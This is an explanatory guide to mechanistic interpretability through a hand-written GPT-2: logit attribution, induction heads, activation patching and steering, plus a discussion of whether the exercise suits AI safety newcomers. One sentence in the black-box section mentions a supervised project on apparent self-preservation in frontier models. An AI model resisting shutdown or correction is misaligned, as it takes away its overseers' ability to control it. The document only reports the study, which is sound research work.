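GPT-2's layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector $x$ that reaches the final LayerNorm is a sum of 170 vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{170}$. These are the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 attention biases and 12 MLP outputs.

Suppose we want to know why the model prefers token $a$ to token $b$. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their rows in the token table, the difference between their logits is

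$$\Delta = (u_a - u_b)\cdot\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

Everything here is additive except $s$, which depends on the whole of $x$. If we take $s$ from the actual run and treat it as a fixed number, the difference splits into one term per component:

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{170} \frac{(c_k - \bar{c}_k)\cdot d}{s} \;+\; \beta\cdot(u_a-u_b), \qquad d = \gamma \odot (u_a - u_b)$$

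where $\bar{c}_k$ is the mean of the entries of $c_k$. This is direct logit attribution. With the variables from the handwritten model, it takes three lines:

```python
def contribution(c, x, a, b):          # c and x: [768], at one position
    d = g_final * (W_E[a] - W_E[b])
    s = torch.sqrt(x.var(unbiased=False) + 1e-5)
    return (c - c.mean()) @ d / s
```

To get each head's output separately, the learner changes the last `einsum` in the attention function to `"b i h d, h d m -> b i h m"`, which leaves out the sum over heads. The 170 contributions and the constant should add up to the model's logit difference, apart from rounding.

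In this example with invented numbers, the vectors have four entries, there are four components, $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0, and $d = (1, 0, 0, -1)$. The variance of the total is 4, so $s = 2$.

| Component | Vector | Dot product with $d$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, -1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (2, 1, -1, -2) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Head B | (-1, 0, 0, 1) | -2 | -1.0 |
| MLP | (0, 2, -1, -1) | 1 | 0.5 |
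| Total | (2, 2, -2, -2) | 4 | 2.0 |

Head A is mostly responsible for the preference, and head B works against it.

The split is exact for this run, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component were removed. Without head B, the total is (3, 2, -2, -3), and LayerNorm would divide by 2.55 instead of 2. The logit difference would rise to 6/2.55 ≈ 2.35, not to the 3 you would calculate from the table.

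A component can also have a large effect on the logits and still score zero when the scale is held fixed. If another neuron added (0, 3, -3, 0), its dot product with $d$ would be 0, but $s$ would grow to 3.81 and the logit difference would fall from 2 to 1.05. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons like this in real models. These "entropy neurons" write in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They make the residual stream longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident.

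The method uses logit differences because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). With two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the correct answer's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73% or from 99% to 99.9%, depending on the starting logits. Comparing " John" with " Mary" also cancels out anything that makes names in general more likely.

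### Where a head looks and what it copies

The forward pass computes queries, keys and values separately, but for understanding a head it's better to multiply the matrices together. Leaving out biases, and writing $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ after LayerNorm,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,x_j^\top}{8}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ sets which positions the head attends to, and $W_V W_O$ sets what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits. A query alone has no fixed meaning, because doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged.

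The information an attention head copies from a position doesn't depend on which position attends to it, and this explains some odd errors. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from " in" or " at" back to an earlier "keep". One makes " mind" more likely after "keep … in" and " bay" more likely after "keep … at". Since it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

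#### Induction heads

With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains " Michael Jordan" and later " Michael" again:

1. In an early layer, a "previous token head" at " Jordan" looks one place back and writes into the residual stream that the token before was " Michael".
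2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second " Michael" has a query that matches positions whose previous token was " Michael". It finds " Jordan".
3. Its OV circuit copies " Jordan", which raises that token's logit.

The early head has changed the key that the later head compares with its query. A one-layer model can't do this, because each of its keys depends only on the token at that position and perhaps on the position itself.

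A TransformerLens demonstration finds induction heads in GPT-2 small by giving it 50 random tokens twice in a row. The model can't know anything about random text, so its predictions are terrible in the first half, but they become very good in the second. An induction head should look 49 places back, to the token after the earlier copy. If the learner's attention function also returns its weights `a`, the test is short:

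```python
half = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, 50))
tokens = torch.cat([half, half], dim=1)                    # [10, 100]
# run the model, keeping one layer's a                     # [10, 12, 100, 100]
score = a.diagonal(offset=-49, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)[..., 1:].mean((0, 2))   # [12]
```

Head 5 in layer 5, counting from 0, scores extremely high.

Elhage and colleagues had a familiar kind of bug in their own matrix library. It used an invalid shortcut, so one diagram in their evidence showed a different quantity from the one they meant to measure. The corrected diagram still shows the previous token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

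Researchers are still revising their account of what these heads do in larger models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues thought the heads were a central driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for one synthetic task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than it had with them. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

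However, predicting synthetic sequences may be an unusually favourable case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks defined by a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on "function vector" heads, especially in the larger models. The output of these heads encodes which task the examples show, and many of them had started as induction heads during training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes another kind of head, which copies whole concepts spread over several tokens. So the induction head is a good first mechanism to learn, but it no longer looks like the main explanation of in-context learning.

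How an induction head forms during training is also becoming clearer, at least in a simplified model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in this model stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only 3 of them account for the head's appearance. The number of training steps before the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the steps.

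### Stopping the forward pass and editing it

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the output then moves towards the first prompt's answer, the activation carried information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

In the clean prompt from the same TransformerLens demonstration, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody, so the next word should be " John". In the corrupted prompt John gives the milk, which makes the answer " Mary". In the handwritten model, only the lines marked "new" differ from the ordinary forward pass:

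```python
from transformers import GPT2TokenizerFast
tok = GPT2TokenizerFast.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
text = "After John and Mary went to the store, {} gave a bottle of milk to"
ids = lambda name: torch.tensor([[50256] + tok.encode(text.format(name))])  # [1, 17]
john, mary = tok.encode(" John")[0], tok.encode(" Mary")[0]

def run(tokens, patch=None):
    x, saved = W_E[tokens] + W_pos[:tokens.shape[1]], []
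    for i, p in enumerate(blocks):
        if patch is not None and patch[0] == i:            # new
            x[:, patch[1]] = patch[2][i][:, patch[1]]      # new
        saved.append(x)                                    # new
        x = block(x, p)
    logits = layer_norm(x, g_final, b_final)[0, -1] @ W_E.T
    return (logits[john] - logits[mary]).item(), saved

clean, acts = run(ids("Mary"))
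corrupt, _ = run(ids("John"))
score = torch.zeros(12, 17)
for i in range(12):
    for pos in range(17):
        patched, _ = run(ids("John"), (i, pos, acts))
        score[i, pos] = (patched - corrupt) / (clean - corrupt)
```

The logit difference should be 4.276 on the clean prompt and -2.738 on the corrupted one. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A patched difference of 0.769 would score 0.5.

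A learner who knows the architecture can predict part of the grid before running anything. The prompts differ only at position 10, so before the first block, patching that position must score 1 and patching any other must score 0. Positions 0 to 9 must score 0 in every layer, because the causal mask keeps them from depending on the changed name. If the grid shows anything else there, the patching code has a bug.

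The rest depends on the trained weights. In the demonstration, the information stays at the changed name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The learner would identify those heads by patching the output of one head at a time in these layers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order, from the whole residual stream down to single components.

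#### Reading the result

A patch only traces what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of the model that handle who the person is, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

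The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with " Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates when both words are present raises the logit of " Prize". The corrupted prompt has random words instead. Copying the clean head output into the corrupted run doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing. Copying only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already reflects both words. In the clean run, the answer breaks if the head output, the neuron's value or either word's embedding is replaced with its corrupted version.

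Copying clean activations into a corrupted run finds which ones are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run finds which ones are necessary for it. The second test misses two redundant heads, because corrupting either one leaves the other working.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When researchers delete a head that copies the right name in such sentences, a backup head takes over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of the deleted head's contribution, so a head that contributed 1.0 would seem to contribute 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found this compensation on ordinary text in several model families. It varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later components overcorrected.

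A head's direct attribution and the effect of removing it can disagree without either calculation being wrong, because removing the head also changes what later layers compute. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which studies how an assigned persona changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output just before the final normalisation, where the change can't affect later layers. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of an ordinary patch gives the effect through later layers.

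The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. Fred Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, to see where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name looked much more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can also mislead. A corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that probability and look like a partial success. Checking the two answers' log-probabilities separately reveals the problem.

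Running every patch separately takes too many runs in a large model, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. Many blamed LayerNorm for the errors in these estimates. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) offered a way to test this, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the method to models as large as GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, so its nonlinearity, though real, evidently wasn't the main source of error.

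The learner can also use the same edit to steer the model's behaviour. In an exercise that Nanda suggested in 2025, the learner collects activations from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts the sad average from the happy one. Adding a multiple of the result to the residual stream while the model writes should make the text happier. This takes one more line inside the loop in the code above, though finding a good multiple takes some trial and error.

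### What the architecture leaves unexplained

Someone who has written GPT-2 can say exactly how neuron 1,000 in layer 6 gets its value, but may have no idea what kind of text makes that value large. To find out, they have to run the model on a lot of text and look at the passages where the neuron is most active. Similarly, one can tell from the architecture that a two-layer model could contain induction heads and a one-layer model couldn't, but researchers found these heads by looking at trained models.

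Even a complete calculation may not give much understanding. Elhage and colleagues rewrote their one-layer model as tables that relate tokens directly to other tokens. This made the algorithm clear, but a single head's copying table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare the result to understanding how to query a large database, which is a kind of understanding, though nobody could keep all the contents in mind.

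The MLPs are even harder to interpret. They hold two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's blocks, and Elhage and colleagues expected that without understanding them, they would understand less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons all write into a stream of 768 dimensions, which is too few for each neuron to have its own, so different pieces of information have to overlap.

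The individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Apart from LayerNorm, one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, and get the same outputs. Neurons are different because GELU acts on each one separately, which somewhat favors representing a single concept in a single neuron. Most neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

One response is the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few recognisable features from a very large set. In September 2025, Nanda still counted sparse autoencoders among the core techniques, but he no longer thought they had transformed the field as he once hoped. He described models as having some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of minor rules that they probably can't. A learner who finishes the exercise should, it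 seems, expect much the same. The learner knows every operation and can use that knowledge to test guesses about the structure, but has to get the guesses from somewhere else.

### Which intuitions carry over to current models

GPT-2's design is old, and recent open models have changed most of its parts. None of the changes below removes the residual stream.

| Change since GPT-2 | What still holds | What needs care |
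|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions: the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and has no position table | Heads look and copy separately | The rule for where to look differs with distance |
| RMSNorm: divides by the root mean square, without subtracting the mean | Direct logit attribution, with the scale held fixed | Subtracting the mean from a contribution now gives a wrong answer |
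| Gated MLPs: each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream | Each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector | A neuron no longer responds to a single direction |
| Shared keys and values: several heads use the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Each head has its own queries and attention pattern, and adds its own output | Editing one key or value affects the whole group |
| Mixtures of experts: a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs | The chosen experts' outputs still add to the stream | A small edit can change which experts run |

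With rotary positions, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} \propto x_i\, W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^\top\, x_j^\top$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. There is now one QK matrix for each distance instead of one for the whole head, while the OV matrix stays as it was. Rotary positions also close off one way of building an induction head. GPT-2 keeps positions in the residual stream, so a head can find the earlier " Michael", fetch its position, and let a later head look one place further on. The version with a previous token head doesn't need this and still works.

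For a gated MLP, the GPT-2 formula changes to

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{gate}) \odot x W_{in}\big)\, W_{out}$$

where SiLU is a curve much like GELU. The last multiplication hasn't changed, so a learner can still split the output into one contribution per neuron. But a neuron's value can now be large and negative as well as large and positive, and both cases need examples.

When attention heads share value vectors, an experiment can go wrong without an error message. The TransformerLens demonstration removes a head from GPT-2 by setting its values to zero. In a model where four heads share their values, the same edit would remove all four. Setting the head's own result to zero, just before its output matrix, removes only that head.

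Mixture-of-experts models are the most awkward case. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that small numerical errors can grow a lot when they change which expert is chosen, and reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for Mixtral in 16-bit arithmetic. A patch changes activations much more than a rounding error does, so part of its effect may come from switching experts. Recording the router's choices with and without the patch would show whether this happened. These models are also large for the amount of computation they do, and in 2025 Nanda advised newcomers to prefer dense models.

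The tools now hide most of these differences. Larson says that TransformerLens 3.0 saves and patches activations in the same way for 48 architectures, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. The learner's `run` corresponds to the library's `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`. The library also has early support for Mamba, which has a residual stream but no attention, so nothing in this section about heads applies to it.

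### Models that write thousands of tokens before answering

The shift to reasoning models may matter more than any of these parts. Leading models now write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In September 2025 Nanda argued that this breaks many standard interpretability methods, because those methods analyze a single forward pass.

The learner's generation loop picks each token at random, so an answer that follows 2,000 tokens of reasoning depends on 2,000 such choices. No gradient passes through these choices, so attribution patching can't trace the answer back to an early activation. Ordinary patching also has trouble. If a patch changes token 30, the model may write a different argument from there on, and position 500 in one run no longer corresponds to position 500 in the other. Even without a patch, two runs on the same prompt can end differently.

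Nanda and his colleagues have tried studying the model's written reasoning itself. They delete a sentence from the reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and see how often the final answer changes. In an invented example, the model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence and 50 of 100 without it. The 30-point drop has a standard error of about 6 points, so the sentence very probably matters. The method needs no access to the weights, and someone who had never written a transformer could use it.

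The older methods still apply to single steps. After the model generates text, a researcher can choose one token, such as the first word of the final answer, feed in everything before it, and split or patch the forward pass that predicts it. This can show which earlier words the model used at that step, but not why it wrote them.

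## Whether the exercise is worth the time

The three parts of the transformer exercise take perhaps 30 to 40 hours. Several researchers, advisers and programme alumni think beginners spend too long on such preparation, though most are criticising courses and coding exercises in general, not this one. In their first week, a newcomer could delete sentences from a model's reasoning and count how often its answer changes, without knowing what an attention head is.

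### Research projects in the same hours

The most detailed criticism comes from a former ARENA participant and teaching assistant who now manages research at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with a correct answer and ready-made tests. Researchers have to design the experiment and set up the infrastructure themselves, and nobody can tell them whether their answer is right. The proposal would therefore replace most of the teaching with four one-week research projects.

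This is a fair description of the transformer exercise. But the proposal would still require people to know the material in ARENA's notebooks and would test applicants on it. In the comments, its author also recommends ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA that spends its second day on transformers. The same author calls writing PyTorch networks and training loops a "small (but crucial!)" part of machine learning. So even this critic seems to want newcomers to do something like the exercise, and would mostly cut what comes after it.

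JamesH, of the ARENA team, replied that four weeks of projects would probably teach more if people already knew the material. He doubted that enough applicants would know it, because people generally struggle to finish the notebooks alone. Another commenter calculated that someone doing one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify.

Beginners also benefit from starting with a problem that has a known answer. A strange result in a first activation patching experiment could come from the model or from a bug, and a beginner may have no way to tell which. When they reimplement GPT-2, they can always check each stage against the reference implementation. After a few dozen hours, however, more practice of this kind adds little, because it never requires them to choose a research question.

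Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether it works. Finding out whether it was right to abandon a project takes weeks, and finding out whether an idea was good takes months. The exercise gives a lot of practice in debugging and almost none in the skills with slower feedback, so it makes sense to do it early and briefly.

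### One month for all the basics

Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers still includes the exercise but limits all the basics to one working month, or about 200 hours. That month also has to cover linear algebra, PyTorch, an interpretability library, some papers and four core techniques: activation patching, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), using sparse autoencoders, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a given part of the model. Spending 40 hours on the transformer uses a fifth of the time, and a learner who spends 60, almost a third, should probably skip the training part.

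After the month, Nanda wants people to start projects of one to five days, even if they don't feel they have finished learning. They can borrow their first ideas, for instance by extending a published paper. They then move on to sprints of one or two weeks, and after each one they drop the project unless it is going very well.

Nanda's 200-hour limit is much stricter than some older advice. Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* sets out a path with several levels of 100 to 200 hours each, for a total of 700 to 1,400 hours. At 10 hours a week, that takes 16 to 32 months, while Nanda's 200 hours take less than five. Mukobi has since moved closer to Nanda's position, and in *ML Safety Research Advice* warns "Beware of studying too much" and recommends one or two classes followed by many manageable projects.

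Neither offers data for a particular number of hours. Nanda has supervised many newcomers, and he calls his guide deliberately opinionated. The limit is still useful because people without one may never start a project, and those who stop at 200 hours can fill any gaps when a project requires it.

### What course surveys can't show

JamesH defends ARENA's current format partly by citing its very positive survey results, in which participants rate their own skills. In the exit survey that O'Rourke and McDougall ran after ARENA's second run, 14 of 16 people strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed. Participants also gave 8 out of 10 when asked whether they would have been unable to learn the material on transformers and interpretability without ARENA.

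These surveys can't isolate the effect of writing a transformer. ARENA had selected the participants from a pool of applicants, so they might have learned the material anyway. They also had teaching assistants, programming partners, talks by researchers and at least 240 hours to study. The survey covers building a transformer and the related interpretability work as a single section, which took eight days. Even a perfect measure of how well people can build transformers wouldn't show whether building one makes them better at research.

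ARENA has also looked at outcomes for applicants near the admission cutoff, which partly addresses the selection problem. JamesH says that attending did affect them, but that this could be because other programmes treat attendance as a signal. ARENA hasn't published this analysis, and it covers the whole programme.

A direct test would be fairly simple. ARENA could randomly assign half of a cohort to write the transformer while the other half spends the same days using TransformerLens. Everyone would then get an unfamiliar experiment with a hidden bug in it, and someone who didn't know the groups would mark their work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

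$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. A gap of half a standard deviation would require 64 people per group. ARENA takes about 75 people a year, so this would take around 20 months. A gap of three quarters of a standard deviation, like the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial of AI help, would require only about 30 per group, which ARENA could manage within a year.

Until someone runs a test like this, the case for the exercise, like the case for doing projects instead, depends on arguments about which skills carry over to research and on what experienced people say.

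### Work that treats the model as a black box

Much safety work doesn't involve examining a model's weights or activations. Behavioural evaluations, or evals, measure what a model can do and tends to do by giving it tasks and examining its responses. The objection to the exercise is that someone who wants to do this work could spend a week writing evaluations instead of building a transformer.

Hobbhahn led the writing of *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) at his own organisation, Apollo Research, and the guide supports the objection. The skills it lists as helpful for evaluators include prompting, fine-tuning, software engineering and scaffolding (building software around a model so that it can use tools and act over many steps), but not building a transformer. According to the guide, evals require less background knowledge than many other fields, and Hobbhahn strongly recommends starting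 with a hands-on project.

In its advert for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo similarly suggests that applicants prepare for interviews with hands-on evaluation projects, such as testing agents in Inspect, a framework maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Parts of the exercise still help evaluators. According to Apollo's guide, people who fine-tune models should know about learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers, all of which come up when training a small transformer. Knowing about tokens also helps. Nanda warns that the wrong chat format may make a model's answers only slightly worse, so the mistake can spoil an experiment unnoticed. Someone who has spent an evening tracking down an extra end-of-text token will probably think to check the format. But an evaluator can learn these things in a day or two while working on an evaluation, so the objection holds for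 the full exercise.

The case against the exercise also has some force within interpretability. Nanda supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in frontier models that began with simple black-box methods and never needed anything more. He advises people to start many investigations by talking to the model. The exercise becomes useful when a project needs to intervene on activations, as many interpretability projects do.

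### A finished GPT-2 as evidence for employers

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Their strongest hiring signal was a recommendation from someone they trusted who had worked directly with the candidate, which they considered much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. This is because senior researchers are scarce, and an organisation with nobody free to supervise a beginner has to be confident that a new employee can work without much help.

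The report summarises impressions, and MATS runs a programme that supplies this kind of recommendation. But the finding is plausible, and it suggests that a copy of GPT-2 would do little to help someone get hired. Solutions are public, and an AI model can write another in minutes, so an employer can't tell from the code whether an applicant understood it.

Other advice gives more weight to public work. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, calls an excellent project "one of the strongest hiring signals" in *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*. Nanda considers public research the best credential, because hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. Both mean work that finds something out. A GPT-2 copy doesn't show that its author can choose a question or cares about safety. Small organisations look for people who care about safety, according to BlueDot's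 *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

The exercise is more useful as preparation for a technical interview than as a CV entry. Applicants to Apollo do a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews on tasks close to the job. An interpretability team that hires the same way could ask a candidate to explain or repair code that edits activations, and having written a transformer should help with that.

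The exercise doesn't prepare people for engineering at a large company, because GPT-2 fits in one file. Nanda says that the engineering bar at most industry labs is much higher than his guide aims for, because their researchers work in a complex codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. Someone who wants experience working in a large codebase would do better to fix problems in an open-source library, which *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests as a week-long project.

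The proposal also argues that ARENA's main current benefit is as a signal to other programmes. At least four people who took ARBOx went on to elite fellowships, but the author suspects they had a very good chance of getting in anyway. If the author is right, people who do the same exercises at home miss most of that benefit, since the signal comes from having been selected. They can partly make up for this by using their finished model to investigate one small question and publishing the result, including what didn't work.

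### When AI writes the research code

Mukobi expects machine learning engineering skills to become less relevant as AI gets better at writing code. *ML Safety Research Advice* mentions a friend of his who had not studied computer science but got into MATS in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code for experiments, and did very well. This is only one case, but current models are far better at programming than GPT-4 was, so this objection to the exercise is stronger now. Mukobi still thinks people should understand the fundamentals of deep learning, because they need them to decide which experiments to run.

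MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do. Seniors notice when generated code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and end up with code that somebody has to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with good research judgement.

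Those senior engineers developed their judgement over years of work on large systems. Forty hours with GPT-2 won't replace that experience, so their example is a weak argument for the exercise.

The exercise can help people check code that works with a transformer's internals. Suppose an agent writes an activation patching script that runs and draws a tidy grid, but has no causal mask. In the earlier example with John and Mary, someone who has written the forward pass knows that patching a position before the changed name must score 0, so any other score there means the script is wrong. Someone who hasn't may look for an explanation in the model instead.

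This advantage may shrink too, since AI models also find bugs. Thomas, for example, learned from ChatGPT that his saved weights kept changing. For now, a researcher is still responsible for deciding whether to believe a result, which is hard without knowing what the code should compute.

A learner can practise debugging by asking an AI model to put one silent mistake into a working copy of GPT-2 without revealing it. The learner uses the symptoms to write down a guess before looking at the code, then finds the mistake. This takes perhaps an hour and is closer to current research work than writing the same model a third time.

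*GPT Adventures* describes a programmer who uses agents to get as much research done as possible but writes every line of a GPT-2 copy by hand in order to learn. This is much like the separation between research and learning that Nanda recommends.

### People who feel unready

In *We do not live by course alone*, an adviser to people entering AI safety describes often being asked which course to take next and often answering "None; go do stuff instead." The adviser had noticed people who had finished several courses trying to decide between ARENA and MATS, as if those were the only choices. *Getting started independently in AI safety* similarly complains that some people push the prerequisites further than they should.

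The transformer exercise can easily become one more prerequisite for starting research. It looks like serious work and is known as a test of readiness, so it gives someone who is afraid of starting research a respectable reason to wait. They can always try another version, and a learner who struggles with the first may conclude that they need a course before they can do the exercise.

Some people have the opposite problem and start a project they can't yet understand. They might spend two weeks on a result caused by a mistake that any introductory exercise would have taught them to avoid. People can usually find out which problem they have by briefly attempting a real project, because they see which missing knowledge is getting in their way. They can't learn this from general advice. BlueDot likewise advises people to see what the work involves before they spend time upskilling.

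Unlike most preparation, such as studying linear algebra, the exercise at least has a clear end. A copy of GPT-2 is finished when its logits match the original's. This can help anxious learners if they also choose their first project in advance and set a date for starting it.

Support from other people may matter more than the material. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, someone who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx says that much of the program's value seems to come from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from studying the same notebooks alone. They base this on surveys and private conversations. If they're right, someone studying alone might gain more from finding a partner than from another 20 hours of exercises.

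#### Ease as a test of fitness

Hobbhahn advises applying for jobs if the exercise felt comfortable and practising first if it felt hard. This advice assumes that comfort is a sign of fitness for the work, but in *Building a transformer from scratch* he calls it only a possible sign and gives no data on whether it predicts success in research.

Someone who finds the matrix shapes obvious will probably have an easier time with interpretability code. But the exercise doesn't test whether people can choose a good question or doubt an exciting result, so many could find it easy and still be poor researchers.

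An invented example shows how this affects the test. Suppose that 20 of 100 learners would do well in research, and that 16 of these 20 find the exercise comfortable. Of the other 80, suppose that 40 also find it comfortable. Then

$$P(\text{does well} \mid \text{comfortable}) = \frac{16}{16+40} \approx 29\%, \qquad P(\text{does well} \mid \text{hard}) = \frac{4}{4+40} \approx 9\%$$

With these numbers, finding the exercise comfortable raises the chance from 20% to only 29%. Finding it difficult lowers the chance slightly more, but the estimate doesn't account for why someone struggles. A beginner may struggle only because they have never used PyTorch, and a month of practice would change that.

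The time someone takes isn't a reliable measure either, since the person who needed nearly 60 hours was already an experienced machine learning engineer. Self-ratings made without trying the exercise are probably even less reliable, judging by the odd scores ARENA's participants gave themselves on arrival.

The exercise is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting careers. It can show someone whether broadcasting, debugging or linear algebra gave them the most trouble. They also learn something from whether they enjoyed the work, though a small research project would tell them more. In Apollo's later guide, Hobbhahn says that a hands-on evals project gives good evidence of where a person's skills are and whether they enjoy the process, the same benefits he had claimed for building a transformer.

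Learners have little reason to wait until the exercise feels easy before applying for jobs or programmes. Ruling themselves out saves only the hours an application usually takes, and the employer makes the decision anyway.

### Cheaper ways to learn the same things

The shortest alternative is to read and run a small annotated implementation, such as Mody's 60 lines of NumPy. A reader can follow a sentence from tokens to logits in an evening. However, code is much easier to follow than to write, and someone who only reads it doesn't find out which steps they have misunderstood. Changing a line and predicting the result before running the code gives some feedback.

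In *Priceless advice from antirez on how to learn LLMs*, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, recommends building a simple network by hand, including calculating its gradients, and then learning how transformers work without having to implement one. That seems sensible for a programmer who wants to use language models well. It's less suitable for someone who plans to edit activations, because they will need the details he skips.

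#### Setting the weights by hand

For interpretability, a better alternative is to set the weights of a tiny transformer by hand so that it carries out a known algorithm. An induction head is a good choice. The vectors can have separate slots for the current token, the position and the previous token, and the model does not need LayerNorm or MLPs.

The first head has to copy each previous token. If every position has its own entry in the position slot, the learner can choose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that the scaled score is

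$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the fifth token, the other four visible positions score 0, so the previous token gets a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+4) \approx 0.9998$. The learner then sets $W_V$ and $W_O$ to copy that token into the slot for the previous token.

The second head compares the current token with the previous-token slot at every position and copies the token from each position that matches. For the text A B C A, it should predict B, but a learner who tries this will find that it predicts A and B equally. The first A has nothing before it, so the first head can attend only to that A and records it as its own previous token. The last A then matches both the first and second positions.

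Adding a start token fixes the problem:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token, as recorded | start | start | A | B | C |

Now the last A matches only position 2, and the head copies B. This takes an afternoon and teaches more about how heads work together than writing the general attention function does. It teaches nothing about training or finding an error in a model with 124 million weights.

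#### Starting with a library

Someone can also install TransformerLens and patch activations on the first day. This gives quick practice with experiments, and Nanda considers proficiency with at least one interpretability library essential. But a beginner may not be able to tell which numbers come from GPT-2 and which come from the library. For example, HookedTransformer changes the weights by default.

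The programmer in *Transformer Lens* wanted to be comfortable with a transformer's internals before trying open problems with the library, so they did the from-scratch tutorial first and found it very useful. Starting with the open problems also works if the learner goes back to write the relevant part of the model whenever a result is confusing.

The times in this table are rough guesses for someone who knows Python:

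| Activity | Hours | Good for learning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and run a short implementation | 3 | The order of the computations | Finding one's own misunderstandings |
| Set a tiny model's weights by hand | 5 | How heads look, copy and combine | Trained weights and debugging |
| Start with a library | 10 | Running experiments | Telling the model's behaviour from the tool's |
| Write GPT-2 and load its weights | 20–30 | Debugging against a known answer | Choosing a question |

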